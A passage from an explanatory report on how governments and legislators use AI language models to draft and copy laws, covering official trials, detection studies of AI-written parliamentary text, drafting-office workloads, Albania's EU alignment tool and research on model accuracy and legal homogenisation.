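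Writing explanatory notes suits a cautious office because a drafter who knows the bill can check a note quickly, and a mistake in the note doesn't change the words of the law. The office wanted to understand the risks before deciding whether to adopt anything. According to *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), its concerns included relying too much on the tool and keeping control of the country's data. The trial tested explanations of laws that people had already drafted, so it can't show whether a model drafts laws well.

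Other official tools also mainly handle the paperwork around legislation. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, which helps staff when opponents file them in bulk to delay a vote. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is extending an older system that classifies legislative material and making it easier for staff to use commercial models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT. The US Department of Transportation plans to use Gemini to draft supporting text for new regulations.

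The British government has published figures for using an AI tool on a consultation, though not for drafting. The tool, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses about reforming the water industry into themes in around two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is still far less work than reading every response, but it suggests that checking may limit how much time such tools can save. Checking a draft law against a whole legal system would presumably take longer.

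### Legislators and staff with public chatbots

Individual legislators began using chatbots before most of these official projects existed. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre enacted the first law known to have come from a chatbot, an ordinance on replacing water meters that council member Ramiro Rosário had written with ChatGPT. The council passed it unanimously without knowing he had used ChatGPT. Schneier thinks Rosário should have told them before the vote, but otherwise approves of what he did.

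Some legislators have used ChatGPT to demonstrate what it can do. In 2023, US congressman Ted Lieu had it write a resolution urging Congress to pay attention to AI, and members of Costa Rica's congress had it draft a bill to regulate AI. Others have used it for ordinary drafting work. Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona state representative, had it help with part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026).

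By 2026, drafting bills with language models was common enough that some legislators no longer kept track of it. Scott Odenbach, a South Dakota representative, has asked Grok for first drafts of bills but couldn't remember which ones. Roe sees this as a continuation of older habits, since legislators have always taken wording from other states and interest groups. "I think it's safe to say there are no original ideas," he told Hult. The comparison is partly fair, but a legislator who asks a chatbot for a draft may not know whose wording it resembles, while one who copies another state's law or a model bill can name the source.

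In surveys by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and their staff in the United States, the share of legislative staff who used AI for their work rose from 20 per cent in 2024 to 44 per cent in 2025. Pluribus News (2025) carried the same figures that August. *A State of the Art Welcome*, a newsletter by McNally for the non-profit POPVOX Foundation, reports that the share of offices with a formal AI policy rose only from 20 to 23.5 per cent over the same year.

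Will Clark of NCSL thinks the true number of users is higher, because the survey counts only staff who are willing to admit using AI. But the 44 per cent covers any legislative work, so it includes staff who used Copilot to tidy up an email as well as those who drafted a bill with it. The figure shows that AI is widely available in state legislatures, but gives little indication of how often staff use it on the text of a law.

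Existing policies differ widely. Slides on NCSL's 2024 survey list offices that ban AI tools, others that tell staff to use their judgement and others that require a security review first. South Dakota's council has no formal policy, and legislators there mostly trust its review of bills to catch mistakes. Idaho's Legislative Services Office issued a guide in April 2026 that takes staff through a real research task with ChatGPT. At the fifth step, staff leave ChatGPT and finish by hand because the result has to be perfect.

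Maggy Krell, a member of the California State Assembly, planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution on 7 December 2026 that would stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. Legislators could still use it to find, compare and summarise laws. Two-thirds of each chamber and then the voters would have to approve the amendment, and any law made in violation of it would be invalid. Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that a machine had made the decision. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that such a rule must be precise about what it forbids and to whom.

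### How researchers look for AI text

Detection software can estimate how much official text a language model wrote, but not who decided what the text should say. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for written statements in the British Parliament and members' written proposals (motions) in the Swedish Parliament.

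They began with 1,400 texts in each language from before chatbots were widely available. A language model summarised each text, and then a model wrote a new text from the summary alone, much as a politician might give a chatbot a few key points. Comparing the originals with the AI versions gave every word and two-word phrase a weight. The detector adds these up for any new text:

s = α + Σ wᵢ × fᵢ

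fᵢ is how often word or phrase i appears, wᵢ is its weight and α is a constant. If s is zero or more, the detector labels the text as AI-written. Each weight starts at (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀), where c₁ and c₀ are the number of times the word or phrase appears in the AI and human texts. A phrase that appears 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human texts starts with a weight of 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes.

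On single paragraphs it had not seen before, the detector was right 95 per cent of the time in English and 97 per cent in Swedish. But it wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of human-written English paragraphs and 4.3 per cent of Swedish ones. It is far more reliable on whole texts because they contain more words. Suvanto and colleagues therefore reported two figures for each period, one for texts flagged as a whole and one for texts with at least one flagged paragraph. For the second figure, they counted only paragraphs the detector classified with high confidence. The table shows both as percentages. The Swedish figures are for the parliamentary session ending in that year, and the data stop in April 2026.

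| Year | UK, whole text | UK, any paragraph | Sweden, whole text | Sweden, any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1 | 2.4 | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 0.3 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| 2026 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.5 | 9.4 |

The first row for each country shows the detector's mistakes, since almost nobody was writing with a language model then. The detector wrongly flagged only one whole text in each country, so the rise in Sweden is hard to explain as error. The British figure of 2.1 per cent is based on far fewer texts. Parliament published about 790 written statements a year over the period, so 2.1 per cent of four months' worth is probably five or six statements.

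The paragraph figures need more care. If p is the true share of texts with AI-written paragraphs, d is the share of those that the detector catches and f is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then:

flagged share = p × d + (1 − p) × f

For British statements in 2026, the flagged share is 0.155, and judging by the 2021 row, the false positive rate f is about 0.024. If the detector catches nine in ten AI-drafted statements, the true share is about 15 per cent. If it catches only half, because ministers' staff edit the text or use a different model from those in the training data, the true share is about 27 per cent. Nobody knows the detection rate d for real statements. Human writing may also have drifted since 2020, perhaps towards phrases people have picked up from chatbots, which would raise f.

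Suvanto and colleagues also searched the texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and "Copilot" and read every match. None of the texts disclosed that a language model had helped to write it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents, but its guidelines aren't binding. Some offices disclose their use of AI in general terms. Australia's federal drafting office, for example, has published a statement on its use of AI, Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2026), and reviews it every year.

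In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) applied Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, to 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources. It flagged almost no text in documents from 2021. In those from early 2026, it flagged an average of 5 per cent of the text of each American document and 7 per cent of each Chinese one, although with so few documents the true averages could be as low as 1 and 2 per cent. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant rise.

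In the United States, the signs of AI-written text came mostly from an army journal and news about completed defence research. Pangram found none in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules and proposals, at least among documents that mention AI. In China, the science ministry and the internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on AI services, had two of the strongest scores. A high score for the regulator's publications doesn't establish that AI wrote the rules. Pangram's maker helped fund the study, and there is little independent evidence on how well the detector works in Chinese.

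The largest collection of legislative text comes from the United States Congress. For the blog post *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the AI detector Pangram on the Congressional Record and every bill introduced since January 2023. Pangram classified about 3 per cent of floor speeches as largely AI-written, compared with 26 per cent of "extensions of remarks", which members submit in writing and which often congratulate a constituent or honour someone's career. AI use was much higher in the House than in the Senate.

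Decker found that members who used AI did not introduce more bills, after accounting for how many they had introduced before. He also had Claude, Anthropic's model, score the political slant of each text. AI-written speeches were more socially progressive than other speeches by members with the same views, but he found no such difference in substantive bills. A reader from the POPVOX Foundation objected that counting bills does not measure AI's effects on their quality, on oversight of government or on help for constituents.

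Decker also withdrew his finding that congressional staff who moved between offices took their AI use with them, which would have meant that it spread from one office to another. AI use was rising in most offices at the time, so an office would usually show more of it after anyone new arrived. His method was supposed to subtract this general rise, but he later found that it had not. With the error corrected, there was no evidence that staff had brought AI use to their new offices, though the post's introduction still states the original finding. He had mistaken a common trend for influence, as a researcher without the shortage scores would in the example of the imaginary coast.

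These studies mostly measure speeches, statements and motions, very few of which become law. Statutes would also be harder to test, because drafters reuse fixed phrases and a model that imitates them will produce much the same phrases, leaving fewer differences for a detector to find. If a legislator asks a chatbot to fetch a foreign clause and keeps its wording, a detector should label the text human, because the foreign drafter wrote it. A detector also cannot identify the AI searches that led Hulse to other states' laws and Priestley to California's, because a search leaves no AI-written text in the bill.

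## Whether AI drafting makes copying faster

A language model can shorten the steps of copying that consist of reading and writing. How much sooner a law passes depends on how long those steps take compared with the rest. Take an invented law that needs 400 days from the minister's decision to the final vote, of which drafting takes 60. A tool that cut drafting time by 70 per cent would save 42 days, about a tenth of the total. If drafting took 240 of the 400 days, the same tool would save 168 days, or 42 per cent. In general:

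share of total time saved = drafting's share of the total × cut in drafting time

Even a tool that wrote a perfect draft instantly would save only 15 per cent of the time in the first case, because 340 days of consultation, negotiation, hearings and votes would remain. The UAE aims to cut the time for lawmaking as a whole by up to 70 per cent. Faster drafting alone could achieve a 70 per cent cut only if drafting took at least that share of the time. Overlapping steps reduce the saving further. If a ministry consults industry for 90 days while its lawyers write, finishing the draft in 18 days instead of 60 saves no time.

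The days saved add up as a law spreads from country to country, but the percentage saved stays the same. Suppose ten countries adopt a law in turn, each starting when the previous one has passed it. If each takes 400 days, the tenth law comes 3,600 days after the first. If an AI drafting tool saves each country 42 days, the gap falls to 3,222 days. But a government that learns from results would also wait to see how the previous law works. If each waits two years, the gap is 10,170 days without the tool and 9,792 with it, a saving of less than 4 per cent.

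### Ready-made texts that went unused

Governments adopted Covid restrictions within weeks in March 2020 without language models, so drafting need not delay a measure that politicians consider urgent. Those texts were often short and relied on existing powers, while a long data protection statute takes more writing. In ordinary times, though, many delays come after a draft exists, as happened with Malaysia's social media ban and the South Dakota property tax bill.

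The best figures on what happens to a text once it is ready come from American cities. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that helps governments apply behavioural science to public services. (Elizabeth Linos is not the Katerina Linos who studied voters.) Each trial tested a letter, email or similar message, such as a simplified letter asking drivers to pay overdue traffic fines. On average, the tested versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a baseline of 15 per cent.

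From March 2021 the researchers spent a year asking every department involved whether it had gone on to use the tested version. Only 20 of the 73 (27 per cent) had. These were about the easiest innovations a government could adopt, because the text already existed, it cost little to send, the evidence came from the city's own residents, and officials had already approved it.

| What the researchers compared | Adopted (%) | Adopted (%) |
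|---|---|---|
| City already sent a similar message / message was new | 67 | 12 |
| Effect in the top third of trials / bottom third | 38 | 17 |
| City's contact for the trial still worked there / had left | 33 | 19 |
| Larger city / smaller city | 32 | 22 |
| Significant positive result / negative result | 30 | 25 |

Whether the city already sent a similar message mattered far more than the strength of the evidence. The gap between trials where it did and trials where it did not was 55 percentage points, or 60 after adjusting for other features of the trials. Experts had predicted a gap of 11. The difference between trials with larger and smaller effects was not statistically significant.

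DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for it, so changing the words is easy. A city that wrote a letter only for the trial has to set up that routine, and the cities that didn't adopt new messages mostly sent nothing. Postage can't explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences in how well cities are run can't explain it either, because the gap also appeared between trials within the same city. When the researchers asked city employees what would help most, they chose priority from decision-makers over money, staff and training, and ranked stronger evidence and reminders last.

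A law needs more than a letter does, including a majority and often a budget, so a ready text probably helps even less with laws. The study suggests that a language model could make it easier to add a foreign clause to a bill the government already means to pass, since this resembles rewording an existing letter. Faster drafting wouldn't provide the routine that is missing when a foreign law needs its own bill and agency, as it was with the new letter. The researchers found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the Brazilian experiment, in which cities that already sent tax letters seemed more likely to be persuaded by evidence, although they note that another model could explain that result.

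### Where reading and writing take most of the time

Some lawmakers have very few staff to help with research and drafting. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) reports that South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff in the United States, roughly 60 people, and that its legislators serve for up to 40 days a year alongside other jobs. Kent Roe, the representative who runs his drafts through Grok, also uses it to check which other states have passed similar laws. Nick Hoheisel, a Kansas representative, said that research that used to take him hours now takes minutes.

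In a part-time legislature, saving a few days can have a large effect because the session ends on a fixed date. A bill that is ready ten days late has to wait for the next session, perhaps a year away, so a tool that saves those ten days brings the law forward by about a year if the votes are there. The calculation for the 400-day law leaves this out because it counts each day saved as one day gained. However, Hoheisel's account is about his own research, and nobody seems to have counted how many bills make a session they would otherwise have missed.

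The time a government takes to notice a foreign law could matter more than the time it takes to draft its own. If officials first hear of a law three years after another country passes it, and then take 400 days to pass their own, the whole process takes 1,495 days. A search tool that cut the three years to 30 days would save 1,065 days, or 71 per cent, without speeding up any drafting. Brazilian mayors who attended a talk about tax letters became more likely to send them, so not knowing about a policy can be what stops a government from adopting it. But many governments already know about a law and don't want it, so hearing of it earlier would change nothing for them.

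Companies already sell software for this step. McQue describes PolicyNote, a FiscalNote product that notifies government agencies of new bills, helps them draft legislation and forecasts what will happen to proposals. FiscalNote says it has clients in all three branches of the US federal government and dozens of other public bodies, but has not disclosed which of them use PolicyNote.

### Albania's use of AI to adopt EU law

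AI drafting should be most likely to speed up copying in countries that want to join the European Union, so they provide the closest thing to a real test. They have to bring their laws into line with the acquis, the EU's existing body of law, which runs to more than 100,000 pages. Their governments know which laws they need and have already decided to adopt them, so translation, comparison and drafting make up an unusually large share of the work.

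Albania's government presented an AI tool for this work in early 2025. The tool is part of an online platform. The Albanian Council of Ministers says more than 1,400 experts use the platform daily, but that figure doesn't show how many use the AI. Prime Minister Edi Rama said he contacted Mira Murati, then a senior executive at OpenAI, the day after ChatGPT's release to ask whether AI could get Albania into the EU faster. In CE Report's *AI to fast-track Albania's EU Integration, says Rama*, he argues that even a mechanical transfer of EU law would need "an army of translators, drafters and law writers", and says Croatia took seven years to join.

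The software translates an EU act into Albanian, compares it with Albanian law and produces a table showing where the two agree and conflict. Experts then decide what to change. Scan TV's *EU integration is being accelerated by artificial intelligence* puts the translation's accuracy above 97 per cent but doesn't define accuracy. If the figure means that 97 sentences in 100 are right, a regulation of 200 sentences would contain about six wrong ones, and an expert would have to read all 200 to find them.

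Neither the government's presentation nor Scan TV's report gives a measured time saving, so the progress of the membership talks has to serve as a rough guide. The EU divides the talks into 33 chapters by subject. Albania had opened all of them by October 2026 and provisionally closed four, according to The Brussels Times' *Albania edges closer to EU membership with key policy chapter closed* (2026). The chapters on science and research, education and culture, and external relations closed in July, and the one on enterprise and industrial policy closed in October.

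Albania wants to close the remaining 29 chapters by the end of 2027, an ambition the European Parliament (2026) has noted. That leaves a little over 14 months, or about two chapters a month. The pace could pick up because chapters often close in batches. But the harder subjects remain, as Tirana Times' *Albania Closes First EU Chapters, Hard Tests Ahead* (2026) stressed in July.

These dates can't show whether the software worked. Albania might have closed fewer chapters without it. The EU has also been keener to admit new members since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which could speed up talks even for a country without AI. A better test would compare Albania with a candidate country that has no such tool, counting the days from the start of each EU act's translation until the matching national law passes.

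The talks also depend on much more than the text of Albania's laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, urges Albania to implement and enforce the aligned laws effectively, and the European Parliament wants thorough implementation. Rama's schedule allows two years after the technical work for politics and ratification by the member states' parliaments, and drafting tools cannot shorten that period.

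Two Albanian organisations, AHC and SCIDEV (2025), criticise the government for using AI to align its laws without a clear legal basis or a comprehensive risk assessment. If a court or the EU later objected, some of the time saved by using AI could be lost.

### The US House Office of the Legislative Counsel

Evidence that AI can slow lawmaking comes from the Office of the Legislative Counsel of the US House of Representatives, whose lawyers turn members' proposals into bills. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises a 2026 investigation for which Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked in or with the office. Congressional staff and outside groups now send the office bills drafted with Claude or ChatGPT. Someone who has advised the office on technology said its lawyers spend longer fixing these bills than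 they would writing them from scratch.

The people Politico interviewed described three kinds of error:

- **Types of funding.** Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said AI struggles to tell whether money should be a tax credit, a tax deduction, a tax exclusion or a grant. The choice changes what people receive. A $1,000 credit takes $1,000 off a tax bill, while a $1,000 deduction takes $220 off for someone who pays tax at 22 per cent.
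- **Definitions.** A bill that defines "state" as the 50 states can shut Washington, DC and tribal nations out of a federal programme.
- **Citations.** Drafts refer to the wrong statutes, which Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, compared to introducing thousands of bugs into the legal system.

Each of these is easy to miss in a draft that reads well. The drafter may not be able to help either, since staff who use AI don't have to "learn the issue as deeply", according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. Counsel who start from a finished text instead of a conversation have to ask what the member wants and also work out which words reflect a decision and which the model supplied.

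The claim that repair takes longer than writing rests on one unnamed adviser, and Politico published no timings. Warren Burke, who heads the office, supported a weaker version in March 2026, when he told Congress that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it. So the problem is older than chatbots, but they let many more people produce such text. Burke added that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", which describes an expected increase more than a measured one.

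The office's workload figures have caused some confusion because its testimony reports rises of both 72 per cent and 5.7 per cent. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* reported the 72 per cent rise in 2025, for the first 60 days of the Congress that began that January. The 5.7 per cent rise, from the 2026 testimony, covers the first 13 months. Subtracting the workload for the first 60 days from the 13-month total shows what happened in the remaining months.

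| Requests to the office | Previous Congress | This Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

If the office counted requests in the same way both times, the surge ended within months, and requests then ran about 6 per cent below their level in the previous Congress. Members may have brought forward work they would have requested later. If AI drafting had spread steadily among staff, requests would have risen further above the previous Congress's level over the year. Burke did not attribute the early surge to AI in the 2025 testimony.

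His figures also show that most drafted bills are never introduced. In the previous Congress, in 2023 and 2024, the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for each of the 10,564 that members introduced. Most of these bills therefore stalled for some reason other than the lack of a draft. The office also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46 per cent more than eight years earlier. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that either chamber had voted on, so the known effects so far are on the office's workload rather than on enacted law.

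### How cheap drafts lengthen the queue

A member who drafts with AI saves time, but the draft joins a queue of others that the same few lawyers have to check. The effect on waiting times can be surprisingly large. If drafts arrive at random and the time each one needs varies widely, a standard result from the theory of queues gives the average time from arrival to completion:

T = 1 / (c − r)

Here c is the number of drafts a team can finish in a month and r is the number that arrive. If a hypothetical team can finish 20 a month and receives 18, a draft spends half a month with the team on average. If arrivals rise by 5.7 per cent, to about 19, that time doubles to about a month. It also doubles if arrivals stay at 18 but drafts take slightly longer to fix, so that the team can finish only 19. If both happen, more drafts arrive than the team can finish, and the backlog keeps growing.

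A short surge also causes delays that outlast it. If arrivals rose by 72 per cent for two months, the team would fall about 22 drafts behind. If arrivals then dropped to 17 a month, the team would need about seven months to catch up. Everyone in the queue would wait longer, including members who did not use AI to write their drafts.

Burke's office sorts requests by how much review they need, and in 2025 it set up its first "formatting only" track, in which lawyers lay out a client's text without any legal review. This shortens the queue, but it also lets a chatbot-drafted bill reach the House without any lawyer in the office having checked its content. An office can also put the leadership's bills first. The longest waits would then fall on minor bills that were unlikely to pass anyway, and a large increase in AI drafts might hardly change how fast important laws pass.

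Hiring more reviewers takes time. The office had 47 attorneys in 2018 and 78 in 2025, but their average experience fell from 15.5 years to about 12. Burke describes a "training bottleneck", in which the lawyers who know a subject best must also train the newcomers, so hiring may slow a team at first. Elsewhere in Congress, fewer people are available to examine bills. Committees have about 40 per cent fewer staff than in 1980, according to Noveck's testimony (2025), and Congress's own research and audit bodies have lost 45 per cent of their staff expertise since the mid-1970s.

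Reviewers could use AI too. The House office already has the Comparative Print Suite, software that shows how a bill would change existing law and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. Some of the office's staff are also testing Microsoft's Copilot for tasks such as legal research. But Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with commercial AI tools that the office's lawyers can't use. While that lasts, AI speeds up the people who submit drafts more than the lawyers who review them.

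### More bills, faster passage and wider spread

AI could increase the number of bills without making any of them pass sooner. It could also help a country pass its own laws faster without spreading them to other countries. If AI helped governments find foreign laws they would otherwise have missed, laws could spread to more countries even if copying each one still took the usual 400 days.

| Possible effect | What a researcher would count | Evidence so far |
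|---|---|---|
| More bills | Requests, drafts and bills introduced | Counted in the US House, but not traced to AI |
| Faster passage | Days from decision to final vote, with and without AI | Targets in the UAE and Albania, but no measured saving |
| Wider spread between countries | How many governments adopt a foreign law, and how soon | None |

House members will very likely introduce more bills in this Congress than in the last. The Congressional Record's *Constitutional Authority Statement* (2026) lists a bill numbered 9,894 on 23 July 2026, about 670 short of the previous Congress's total with more than five months left. But the number of House bills had already risen from 6,536 in 2015–16 to 9,709 in 2021–22, almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Decker found that members who used AI introduced no more bills than expected from their earlier record, so the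 rise in the total probably has other causes.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI drafting makes laws pass faster or spread more widely. Such a study would be difficult because chatbots became available to nearly every government at about the same time, making them a common shock like the pandemic discussed in earlier sections. The spread of laws among American states was also already speeding up before chatbots existed. Faster spread after 2022 would therefore not be enough to show that AI was the cause.

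The argument about the slowest step suggests a better test. If AI speeds up copying, the effect should be largest for long technical laws, laws in a language that few local officials read, and parliaments with few drafters, because reading and writing took longest in those cases. It should be close to zero for a one-page law between two well-staffed countries that share a language. A researcher could compare these groups before and after governments started using the tools. An equal speed-up in all groups would suggest that something other than drafting had changed.

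## Whether AI drafting makes copied laws better or worse

Dorrell and Jansa found that copied laws in the American states were about 12 per cent less successful than tailored ones. Language models could narrow that gap, because they can compare several countries' laws and fit a draft to local statutes in minutes. They could also widen it by leading many governments to the same text, applying the wrong country's rules or inventing references. Nobody seems to have compared the results of laws drafted with and without AI. The available evidence comes from related subjects, such as hiring, computer code and tests in which models answered legal questions or wrote justifications for bills.

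### Many governments, few models

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is a shared flaw, just as one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order, and each firm ranks the candidates with either its own recruiter or the shared algorithm.

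Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A good ranking lists them in that order, while a bad one moves the best candidate to the bottom. Each recruiter produces a good ranking 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other recruiter. The algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire, before the firms know which of them will choose first.

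| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it and expect 5.0 each, less than the 5.2 they would have expected if both had kept their recruiters. The best candidate goes unhired only when both rankings are bad, which happens 16 per cent of the time with two recruiters (0.4 × 0.4) and 20 per cent of the time with the shared algorithm.

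This result depends on the firms competing for the same person. Two countries can both pass the best available law, so the paradox doesn't carry over directly to legislation. If a model proposed a good law 80 per cent of the time and an unaided drafter 60 per cent of the time, each government would do better with the model. But governments could lose variety. If ten unaided drafters worked independently, the chance that all ten would choose a bad law is about 1 in 10,000. If all ten governments took the same model's answer, it would be 1 in 5. A government that learns from results abroad needs at least one other country to have tried something better. Drafters already copy one another, though, so the loss would be smaller than these figures imply.

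In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm leaves more people without jobs, arguing that the number of jobs stays the same. They accept that a single algorithm loses information that a varied set would supply, and that it tends to favour familiar options over untried ones. Combining many algorithms into one could solve this, though they doubt that it is always practical. For a drafting office, the equivalent would be to ask several models and compare the answers.

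They also point out that a shared algorithm makes faults easier to find and correct. That advantage is weaker for laws, because a developer can fix a model once for all its users, but each parliament would still have to amend the statute it had already passed.

Using several models may not restore much variety. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reviews evidence that models from different developers give very similar answers to open-ended questions. In the closest test on legal text, *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six families of models draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, a single model played six or seven characters who debated and voted on the text. The constitutions shared a common core but also had real differences.

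The drafts converged on 11 of the 50 topics in their 627 clauses, including due process and protection from arbitrary termination. On the other topics, each model family had its own emphasis. The Z-AI model devoted half its clauses to cognitive autonomy and expression, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-OSS. Governments that consulted different models might therefore agree on the basics and differ on the rest, while governments that consulted the same model would also share its slant. The drafts were written for an imaginary community, and real countries' existing laws, courts and voters would push their drafts further apart.

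### Wording and substance

Laws can become more alike in wording without becoming more alike in what they do. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied this distinction in 61,565 programs submitted to online contests between 2019 and mid-2026. He compared the programs within each contest by their text and, separately, by their approach to the problem, much as researchers compare bills by shared phrases or by meaning. After the release of ChatGPT, the programs grew steadily more alike in their text, but he found no significant change in how similar their approaches were.

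Burtch's clearest example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that lets others repeat a program's results. Programmers had long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and by May 2026 it appeared in 91.9 per cent of the submissions that set a seed. Variable names and the code for loading data also converged, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. Burtch argues that people specify what they care about and leave the rest to the model, which fills the gaps with the same defaults for everyone.

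Much of a statute consists of details that a request for a law leaves open. A minister who asks for a social media ban for under-16s has chosen the age, but may leave the model to define "social media", set the fine and decide who hears appeals. Those details would converge across countries, and definitions and penalties determine what a law does. South Africa and Botswana, for example, used nearly the same words for their offence of spreading false information about COVID-19 but set very different maximum prison terms. Shared defaults can also help, since a common definition is easier for companies that operate in several countries.

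Burtch found that contests with more AI-written code also had slightly more similar approaches, although this link was only about half as strong as the one for the text. The result may understate how far laws would converge. Contestants win by finding a better approach than their rivals, so they have a reason to choose it themselves rather than leave the choice to AI. A legislator with two staff and a deadline has less reason to do so.

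Variety also depends on how governments set up their tools. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, show mathematically that a shared model can pull writers towards one style, while models that adjust to each writer can preserve differences. New Zealand's drafting trial used something like the second approach. Apolitical reports that the team trained a small model on examples of New Zealand legislation and ran it on servers in the country. A government that does this would probably get more local wording than one that uses a public chatbot, but its policies wouldn't necessarily be better.

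### Which country's law a model assumes

A model may also supply rules from the wrong legal system. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a report that accountants in Canada had to correct AI tax guidance that applied American rules. They gave seven models 60 short topics, such as legal protections against discrimination, without naming a country. Each model received every topic in English and Mandarin Chinese under three sets of instructions, and a bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

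When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5 per cent of the English answers assumed American rules, and 53.3 per cent of the Chinese answers assumed China's. All seven models showed this pattern, including the three from Chinese developers. The models assumed one country's rules less often when they could answer freely. With no added instruction, about 70 per cent of the English answers from American models compared several countries or stayed general.

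*Location Not Found* (2026) found a similar tendency towards American answers across several languages. The bias was strongest on questions about language and about government and infrastructure, and weakest on leisure and culture. Models seldom framed an answer explicitly around the United States, so a user might not notice the assumption.

Neither study asked a model to draft a law, and nobody seems to have tested whether models favour American, British or EU rules when they draft for another legal system. Drafters would normally tell the model which country the bill is for, which should prevent the crudest mistakes. But the model could still use that country's legal terms while taking the law's structure from the country best represented in its training text. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review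 evidence that models lean towards the norms of English-speaking and wealthy populations. They also warn of a feedback loop in which text written with models shapes later writing and models. Statutes drafted with models could become part of this loop, since developers can train on published laws.

The language of the prompt could also affect which country's law a drafter copies. If French prompts worked as Chinese ones did in Wang and Suresh's test, a drafter in Gabon who wrote in French might receive text closer to French law than to the law of Gabon's neighbours. This is a guess, because the test covered only two languages.

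Even without AI, governments tend to follow countries that are large, rich, nearby or often in the news, and few officials can read a statute from a distant country in an unfamiliar language. A model can translate it for them. Using a model would improve on current practice if officials asked for examples from countries with similar problems, but would reinforce it if they accepted the first example the model produced. It is not known which happens more often.

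### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The most relevant test of accuracy is *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, March 2026), which used 15 Romanian legislative proposals and their official explanatory memoranda, the documents in which sponsors justify a bill. Lucau and Voicu showed six models the changes each proposal made and asked each model five times per proposal for the most likely justification. Another AI model then scored the 450 answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the official memoranda.

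| Model | Overall closeness | Coverage of the arguments | Factual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.45 | 4.09 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.37 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.64 | 4.40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.75 |

The top three models were nearly tied on overall closeness, but their answers were less reliable in detail. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap between covering the right arguments and getting the facts right. Its answers included invented article numbers and wrong dates in otherwise competent explanations, where a legislator without expert help would struggle to spot them.

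The models did best on copied law. Bills that implemented EU directives or made procedural changes scored 4.53 on average, while a proposal to reserve funds for a particular religious institution scored 3.93. Lucau and Voicu suggest that the reasons for bills based on familiar templates are predictable, whereas a model's training text contains little about local politics. If the same holds for drafting, models will be most reliable on laws that many countries share and least reliable at fitting a borrowed law to local circumstances.

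The scores need some caution because the AI judge gave none below 3 and tended to score longer answers higher, which the top three models produced. The test was also about justifying bills, and writing a statute is harder in some respects, because a wrong number can change the law rather than just mislead a reader, as it might in a memorandum.

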